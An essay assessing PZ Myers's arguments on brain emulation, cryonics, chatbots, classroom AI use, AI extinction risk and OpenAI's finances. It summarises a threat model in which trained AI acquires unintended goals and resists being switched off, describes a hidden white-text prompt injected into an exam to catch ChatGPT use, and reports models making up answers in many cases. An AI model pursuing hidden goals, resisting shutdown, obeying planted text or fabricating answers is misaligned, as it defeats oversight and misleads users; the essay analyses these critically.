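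Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, made the decisive reply in the comments. He pointed out that the brain, body and surroundings can all speed up by the same factor. The emulated person could then no longer hold a normal conversation with people outside, but could still exchange text and recordings with them. *Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* (2013), an unsigned response to Myers, quotes Shulman's reply.

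So Shulman was right about speed, and Myers was right only that a brain needs a body. Myers didn't mention that signal delay sets a practical limit on speed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the fastest signals cross the brain in about a millisecond. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so the processors of a real-time emulation can be no further apart than that. At a thousand times normal speed, they would have to be within 300 metres of each other. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought early emulations might run slower than real brains if computing power was scarce.

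### How exact must the copy be?

*Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* also accuses Myers of attacking one level of detail in the roadmap as if it were the only one. Myers accepted in the comments that researchers could do without molecular detail if they instead worked out a brain region's inputs and outputs and modeled what happens in between, as some were already doing for parts of the hippocampus. He was criticizing people who wanted to copy the parts without understanding them.

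Myers was partly right about the roadmap. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation requires little understanding of the brain as a whole, but they want accurate models of its components. They did not ask for the chemical state of every nucleus. The unsigned reply, however, makes slicing and scanning sound more optional than it is, because the roadmap concentrates on levels of detail that require it. Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that if an emulation needs more than the electrical properties of neurons, mapping the necessary proteins and other molecules would be a major research challenge.

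Myers returned to the subject in 2015, after the *New York Times* published an essay by Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University. In *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation*, Myers quotes Miller's argument that even a complete connectome, or map of neurons and their connections, would not capture a mind. The strength of a synapse can change within thousandths of a second as signals arrive, and over minutes to years as the brain learns. Each synapse contains more than a thousand kinds of protein and may need a record of its own history to determine how easily it will change next. Miller compared giving a synapse one fixed strength to describing air traffic by the average number of flights between airports. His "wild guess" was that a connectome of a whole human brain was centuries away.

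The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Miller had ignored the pace of progress. He said that people once thought flying machines were more or less impossible, and that nobody could have imagined sequencing a genome for a thousand dollars. He expected uploading within a century or two.

Myers mocked this faith in progress, joking that jet-packs must be due any day, and still agreed with Miller about the brain's complexity. But he saw that relying on complexity alone invites this kind of reply, so he added an argument from specificity. His brain and Jeffrey Dahmer's are about equally complex, but a simulation of Dahmer's would not help Myers survive. This weakens Marcus's examples, since the first aeroplane did not have to be an exact copy of a particular bird. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise distinguish an emulation that behaves like a typical human from one that keeps most of a particular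 person's memories and skills.

Myers claimed that a copy of a brain must be accurate down to the arrangement of individual molecules and the concentrations of ions in tiny compartments. Someone would have to freeze the whole brain instantly, record everything, and restart it all at once. He suspected that physical limits ruled this out.

A commenter objected that the copy need only resemble the original as closely as a person waking up resembles the one who went to sleep. Myers answered that last night's brain was just as specific as this morning's, whereas a scanner's errors would not produce an earlier version of anyone. He had a point, because a brain changes overnight in ways that keep it working, and random errors might not keep it working.

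But living brains also undergo a lot of random change. Heat constantly jostles their water molecules and ions, and cells replace most of the proteins in their synapses within days or weeks. Yet some memories last for decades, so they must depend on something coarser than the exact position of each molecule, such as the size of a synapse or the number of receptors in it. Myers allowed that there might be "a fair bit of slop", but suggested that placing synapses to within a tenth of a micron, with similarly small chemical errors, might produce someone who seemed to have been electrocuted, dropped off a building and hit with a hammer. He gave no basis for this estimate, and people often survive serious head injuries with their memories and personality largely intact.

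Neuroscientists don't agree on how much detail matters either. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 of them, including memory specialists. Of these, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the pattern of connections and the strength of synapses, but they reached no consensus on which physical features were critical or at what scale. As McKenzie explains in *How likely is brain preservation to work*, the respondents received published findings on aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation before giving their estimates. The median estimate was a 40 percent chance that researchers could recover any long-term memories from a static record of brain structure, and the same chance that a preserved brain could provide the basis for an emulation. The median predicted date for a human emulation was around 2125, which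 fits Marcus's forecast.

This is only a survey of opinion, and its organisers favour brain preservation. Nobody has yet read a memory from a preserved brain, and the Brain Preservation Foundation's *BPF Video Series Episode 1 of 8* page describes the presence of useful memories as still to be validated. But the survey shows that many neuroscientists take seriously something Myers considered impossible, even though they can't say exactly what would need to be recorded.

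### What the brain maps have shown

Myers was more generous to scientists who mapped brains without promising immortality. In *Reconstructing a brain* (2015), he praised Jeff Lichtman's group for reconstructing 1,500 cubic microns of mouse cortex, which contained about 1,700 synapses. He noted that the group had fixed the tissue with osmium tetroxide, which makes membranes stand out but destroys much of the chemistry. The images showed the shapes of cells, and researchers could only infer how the cells had worked.

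Ten years later the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 670,000 times the volume of Lichtman's speck. The team recorded the activity of some 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They then fixed the tissue, cut it into nearly 28,000 slices and used software to trace more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. The increase in volume equals just over 19 doublings, and about 20 more would reach the size of a human brain. Marcus was right that mapping would improve quickly, and Miller's guess of centuries now looks pessimistic. But people still have to correct the software's mistakes, and slicing a larger volume without losing any tissue is another problem.

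MICrONS also partly answered Myers' complaint about function, because the researchers had both activity and wiring for many of the same cells. They could record the activity only because the mouse was alive and had neurons engineered to glow when active. Nobody can record a whole human brain this way. Other researchers have begun to add chemical information. In 2025 a group published LICONN, a method that swells tissue in a gel so that researchers can trace its neurons and locate selected proteins with an ordinary light microscope. This provides more than the neurons' shapes, but far less than the complete chemical inventory Myers demanded.

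The best evidence against Myers's demand for molecular detail comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation in which every neuron is the same simple unit, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. They set the strength of each connection by counting synapses, and determined whether each neuron excites or inhibits others with software that infers its neurotransmitter from images of the brain. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of the model's predictions about which neurons take part in feeding.

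A simulation built from a sliced and scanned brain can reproduce some real behaviour with almost no molecular information. But Shiu's simulated fly doesn't learn, its neurons don't fire until stimulated, and it leaves out most of the chemicals that alter a fly's mood and alertness. It also doesn't answer the objection about specificity, because nobody knows what the one fly that was mapped had learned, so nobody can check whether the simulation retains it.

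In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a version of this model to a simulated body that walked, groomed itself and ate. The demonstration adds less than it might seem to, because the brain model supplied only a handful of commands and separate software turned them into leg movements. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that copying a brain without its spinal cord would lose learned control of the body. Two fly connectomes released in 2025 should help, because they include the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of the spinal cord.

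Myers complained in 2012 that scientists couldn't even model a nematode, with its 959 cells. Biologists had known the wiring of the nematode *C. elegans* since 1986. A Chinese team came closer to modeling it in December 2024 with BAAIWorm, which simulates 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in detail, along with a muscular body in fluid. The simulated worm zigzags towards food much like a real one. But the team had to adjust the strengths of the connections between neurons to match recorded brain activity, because the wiring diagram doesn't include them.

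An experiment on living worms shows why this is difficult. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The results often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because some neurons release molecules that act on distant cells without synapses. This supports Miller and Myers. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats recording brain activity as a separate field alongside mapping and simulation. The median respondent to the neuroscientists' survey didn't expect a true worm emulation until around 2045, so Myers' complaint about the nematode still has some merit.

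### Cryonics

Cryonics raises the same questions about preservation, but its customers often hope to be revived in a body. In *How to live forever* (2015), Myers discussed a two-year-old girl from Thailand who had died of brain cancer. Technicians from Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, replaced her blood with medical antifreeze and shipped her body to the United States on dry ice. Alcor then removed her brain and stored it at −196°C. Myers compared this to the ancient Egyptian procedure of removing organs, drying the body in salt and treating it with resins. He thought both were elaborate rituals in which people destroyed the tissue while hoping to preserve the person.

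A commenter who identified herself as a cryobiologist agreed with Myers about revival. Some animals survive freezing, she wrote, but biologists don't know how and can't give that ability to whole animals that lack it. The girl's case was especially unpromising, since surgeons had removed much of her brain and Alcor's own staff said that the antifreeze shrinks what it preserves.

The comparison with mummies is less convincing as an argument against preservation in general, because Egyptian embalmers usually threw the brain away, and nobody can recover information from a missing organ. *Refactoring cryonics as structural brain preservation* proposes that the field aim to preserve the structures that encode memory and personality, whether or not the method uses extreme cold. On that view, electron microscopy can at least show whether a method keeps the brain's wiring intact, and McIntyre and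 Fahy's method passed that test. Their success doesn't vindicate what Alcor did to the girl, because Alcor used a different process under much worse conditions. It also doesn't help anyone who hopes to be revived in the same tissue, since glutaraldehyde makes that nearly impossible.

Myers also doubted that a future society would bother to revive anyone. Europeans ground up Egyptian mummies for medicine and put others in museums, and he expected Alcor's tanks to end up as exhibits about Americans obsessed with immortality. Some readers replied that they would gladly revive an ancient Egyptian just to ask questions. The answer depends on what revival costs and whether the people alive then feel any duty towards the dead, so better microscopes can't settle it.

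Myers also rejected what he called a transhumanist version of Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Cryonicists similarly say that a small chance of revival is better than none. Myers replied that one might as well spin in circles while reciting the Lord's Prayer backwards, in case that teleports one into the future.

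His joke is a good reply to anyone who thinks any chance above zero justifies cryonics, because every silly ritual has such a chance. It is a weaker reply if there is evidence that the probability is substantial. Zeleznikow-Johnston reports that 334 American doctors put the chance of preservation working at 25 percent under ideal conditions, while the neuroscientists' figure for emulation was 40 percent. But those estimates assume that preservation goes well. If the 40 percent is right, and there is an even chance of each of three further things, the overall chance falls to 5 percent: technicians must reach the body in time, the organisation must keep the brain safe for a century or more, and someone must then choose to revive it. The even chances are only illustrative, but at odds like these cryonics is an ordinary long shot, and whether to choose it depends on its cost and what else the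 money could do.

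## Rationalists, AI risk and language models

Myers argued against brain uploading but did not oppose artificial intelligence. In a July 2012 post on Freethought Blogs, he wrote "I'm not anti-AI" and said he expected great advances, but he objected to slicing and scanning brains as a way to achieve them. He joked that if singularitarians had been nineteenth-century engineers, they would have planned the future of transport by cutting up horses and replacing their muscles with hydraulics.

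The joke's comparison still holds, but it partly works against Myers. Engineers got past the horse by building locomotives that were nothing like horses, and AI researchers have done something similar. OpenAI built ChatGPT without scanning a brain. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns to predict text, and its artificial neurons only loosely resemble real ones. Myers' objections about fixatives, ion concentrations and the speed of simulated neurons apply to a machine that has to reproduce a brain, but they don't show that a capable machine is impossible or that one would be safe.

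Myers's posts about current AI systems are mostly short reactions to news stories and contain much less argument than his writing on brains.

### What Myers thinks a chatbot does

His clearest account is in Pharyngula's *Oh god…Dawkins said what now?* (2026). The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins had spent nearly two days talking to Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. He gave it the text of a novel he was writing, found its comments so perceptive that he told the chatbot it must be conscious, and named it Claudia. When he told it that restless legs had got him out of bed, it replied "I am glad" and explained that this was because he had come back.

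Myers answered that there is no Claudia, only an algorithm that echoes text from the internet by chaining together phrases people have used in similar contexts. He said it had memorised remarks like Dawkins' and the usual responses to them, and had put together a reassuring reply that would keep Dawkins typing.

Myers is right that the conversation is poor evidence of consciousness. People constantly write about being glad or lonely, so a system trained on their writing will produce such sentences whether or not it feels anything. But Myers skipped another of Dawkins's arguments. Dawkins asked what consciousness is for if these machines aren't conscious. That argument depends on an ability working the same way wherever it occurs. A pocket calculator divides without experiencing anything, but we can infer little from that about what conscious thought does for a person doing long division.

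Myers added that being an evolutionary biologist gives Dawkins no authority on consciousness. The New England Skeptical Society's *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026) makes the same complaint more gently, noting that Dawkins seems not to have consulted an expert. The complaint also applies to Myers, a developmental biologist, when he writes about language models, and his description of how they work is not very accurate.

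A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It doesn't look up phrases and join them, although it can memorise passages that occur often in its training text. The model splits the existing text into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers. Layers of calculation adjust each list using the others, so "bank" ends up with different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". The model uses the result to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of values in these calculations to make the correct next token more probable. They then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a program's checks.

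Echoing cannot explain the best results. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, so the models had no existing proof to repeat. They presumably reused techniques from published papers, as mathematicians do.

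### The "bullshit" charge

Other critics call the output of language models "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. Myers doesn't use the term in his posts on Dawkins, OpenAI or the rationalists, though his account of Claude is close to Frankfurt's idea.

Frankfurt's example is Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out and told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein objected that she had no idea how a run-over dog feels. In a passage that Naked Capitalism (2023) quotes in an attack on ChatGPT, Frankfurt explains that Pascal wasn't lying, because a liar must believe the statement is false. She wasn't concerned with whether it was true, and Frankfurt regards this indifference as the essence of bullshit.

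Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply the idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They prefer "bullshit" to "hallucination", the usual name for a model's false statements, because they think the model is indifferent to truth even when it is right. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is up to. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. Myers' suggestion that the program built its reply to make Dawkins respond would fit either kind.

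The charge has a sound basis in the first stage of training, which rewards a model for predicting a common falsehood when the text contains it. Researchers can measure, at least roughly, whether the indifference survives later training. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and records what they do when they don't give the right answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed wrongly in 59 percent of these cases. This figure excludes the questions it got right, so it isn't the error rate for the whole test. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, the firm reported 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

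The high figures support the critics. People would soon stop trusting someone who made up an answer more than half the time when they didn't know. But all four systems are language models, so the range from 4 to 59 percent suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers build and train them.

The proofs are a weaker answer to Frankfurt's charge than they might seem. Lean rejects any invalid step, so a proof that passes is correct whether or not the model had any concern for truth. But the proofs are strong evidence against the idea that a model only rearranges familiar phrases.

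### AI in the classroom

In *I’m just an old fuddy-duddy, I guess* (Freethought Blogs, 2025), Myers planned to be the "stick-in-the-mud" who fails students for using ChatGPT. A year later, his university required every syllabus to include a statement on AI, and his statement for cell biology was "NO AI ALLOWED". In *Technology is killing some people’s ability to think* (Pharyngula, 2026), he plans to enforce the ban by having students write exams by hand in class and by reading drafts of the lab reports they write at home.

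He had been reading about Jason Gibson, an instructor in Mississippi who used white text in an exam question to hide a command to insert the word "Madagascar" where it made no sense. Gibson said 32 of his 35 students failed that part of the exam. Myers was appalled that they had pasted in the question and handed in the answer without reading either. The trick catches only the laziest cheats, and it could mislead a blind student whose software reads the hidden command aloud.

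Handwritten exams are a sensible response however good AI becomes, because their purpose is to find out what the student can do. Myers' confidence about lab reports seems less justified. He thinks entering the data would take students longer than writing the report, and that AI handles the odd results undergraduates get badly. But students often already have their data in a spreadsheet, which current systems can read and analyse. The drafts are probably the better safeguard.

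Cheating is also hard to reconcile with the view that these systems only echo. Pharyngula's *No! You're saying students cheat?* (2026) discusses a difficult economics course that had never enrolled more than 30 students. When the professor switched to take-home exams, 86 signed up and the average midterm score was 96 out of 100. If AI produced many of those answers, as the professor concluded, it did well on a hard economics exam.

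### Extinction risk

Myers turned to the rationalist community, the network around LessWrong, in April 2026, after police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man had read Eliezer Yudkowsky, the community's best-known writer on the dangers of AI. In Freethought Blogs' *It's going to get ugly on the AI front* (2026), Myers called anyone who cites Yudkowsky a victim of "extreme derangement" and the LessWrong crowd's ideas nonsense. He doesn't discuss effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good, or longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, though both have followers among the rationalists.

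The insults take up much of the space, and the crime is no evidence of whether Yudkowsky is right. Myers mainly argues that AI is "not superintelligent, or even intelligent at all", only a tool that bad people can use to do bad things.

He has to answer the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to a summary by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, the book argues that nobody knows how to make an advanced AI act in line with human interests, so building a superintelligence with anything like current techniques would be fatal. Developers train a model until it behaves well rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve after somebody has switched the machine off. Yudkowsky and Soares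 expect that nobody could stop such a machine if it could also plan and invent far better than people can.

Myers' remark doesn't answer this argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody has built a superintelligence yet. Calling AI a tool is also a weak reply, because companies sell systems that carry out long tasks without supervision. Whether such a system is conscious or "really" intelligent doesn't matter if it is good at getting results. Myers would need to show that nobody can build the machine Yudkowsky and Soares describe, or that people could control it. There is plenty of room to doubt their argument. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* also rejects their conclusion, but takes seriously how many people in the industry are worried. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that things go "really really badly"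 at 25 percent.

Myers attributes such worries to hype. He wrote that AI's promoters exaggerated its power until they were claiming that it might end humanity. This explanation is somewhat plausible, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Goudarzi (2023) reports that Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also signed it, and he had just left Google so that he could speak freely. Hype explains Yudkowsky's warnings even less well, since he has been warning about AI for some twenty years and wants the companies to stop.

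Myers also quotes another writer, who argued that anyone who believed the executives' talk of extinction would be rational to use force, and that the industry should therefore take responsibility for the result. "That's fair", Myers replied. The argument isn't quite fair, because force is only rational if it would work. Burning down one executive's house wouldn't stop OpenAI, let alone its competitors. Yudkowsky and Soares instead want governments to agree on an international ban.

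### Parrots, pauses and present harms

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Aaronson has argued that people who think language models are mere parrots have no reason to want a pause, since on their view the next model will only be a slightly more fluent parrot.

The argument works against anyone who dismisses the technology and still fears where it is heading. It doesn't apply to Myers, who said he would vote to stop a local data centre for different reasons. He called data centres environmental catastrophes that invade people's privacy and contribute little to society except billionaires' profits. They could do all of that even if language models only parrot text. But these are reasons to regulate electricity, land and personal data, and a six-month pause on new models would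 leave every existing data centre running.

For Myers, the "real danger" is described in another passage he quotes, which lists inequality, a technology oligarchy, higher electricity bills, a flood of machine-made text and pictures, and companies such as Amazon and Duolingo that have cited AI while cutting jobs. One reader objected that AI can't be both useless and good enough to take people's jobs. Another replied that an employer may accept worse work if it costs less. That is possible, and some employers may also be blaming AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

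This is Myers' strongest argument, and people who know the technology well agree with much of it. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) accept the complaints about land and energy prices and note that opposition crosses party lines in the United States. But they worry that data centres distract from the larger problem of AI companies' growing wealth and political influence.

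Myers is wrong to treat these harms as a reason to dismiss the others. A few rich companies racing for profit could raise electricity bills now and build something dangerous later, and the more political influence they have, the harder it would be to stop them. His complaint about who controls AI makes the rationalists' fears somewhat more plausible.

He also says little here about the religious side of AI forecasting. He had compared cryonics to Egyptian funeral rites and Pascal's wager, and readers have often seen a similar pattern in predictions of a superintelligence that will save or destroy everyone. The resemblance may explain why some people find the predictions attractive, but it can't show whether they are true.

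### OpenAI's money

In July 2024, Myers had looked at who profits in *We're talking big money here, Sam* on Freethought Blogs. He used what appears to be another writer's breakdown of OpenAI's finances, which put revenue at $3.5 to $4.5 billion a year, against about $7 billion for training AI models and $1.5 billion for staff. Those costs total $8.5 billion, which matches the breakdown's $5 billion shortfall if revenue is at the low end. Myers' summary that OpenAI was spending roughly twice what it made is fair.

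But the $7 billion probably wasn't all for training. It included $4 billion for ChatGPT, and according to the breakdown, OpenAI was renting 350,000 servers at $1.30 an hour, which comes to almost exactly $4 billion a year. Since 290,000 of those servers were working on ChatGPT, most of that money seems to have gone to answering users. This matters because a company can cut back on training new models, but it has to pay for computing every time somebody uses an old one.

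The pay at OpenAI bothered Myers most. The median engineer there had a base salary of $300,000, about four times his own, plus $625,000 in stock.

By 2026 investors had shown they would cover far larger losses. Semiautomatic Waffle (2026), a personal blog, cites reports that OpenAI raised around $110 billion at a valuation above $700 billion. That is 22 times the 2024 shortfall, though it doesn't show whether OpenAI makes a profit. Sceptics doubt that the industry can make one. DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that AI companies can no longer afford to subsidise their prices and that business customers have lost enthusiasm as the subsidies shrink. It also ridicules an estimate that values the market for AI business applications at $22.7 trillion, about 70 percent of US output.

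These sceptics expect AI companies to earn too little, but Schneier and Sanders fear they will capture the value of entire industries. Myers has made both kinds of complaint. He called OpenAI's spending a "boondoggle" in 2024 and AI a source of billionaires' profits in 2026. Both complaints can be true for a while, because founders, early investors and well-paid engineers can get rich from a rising share price while the company loses money.
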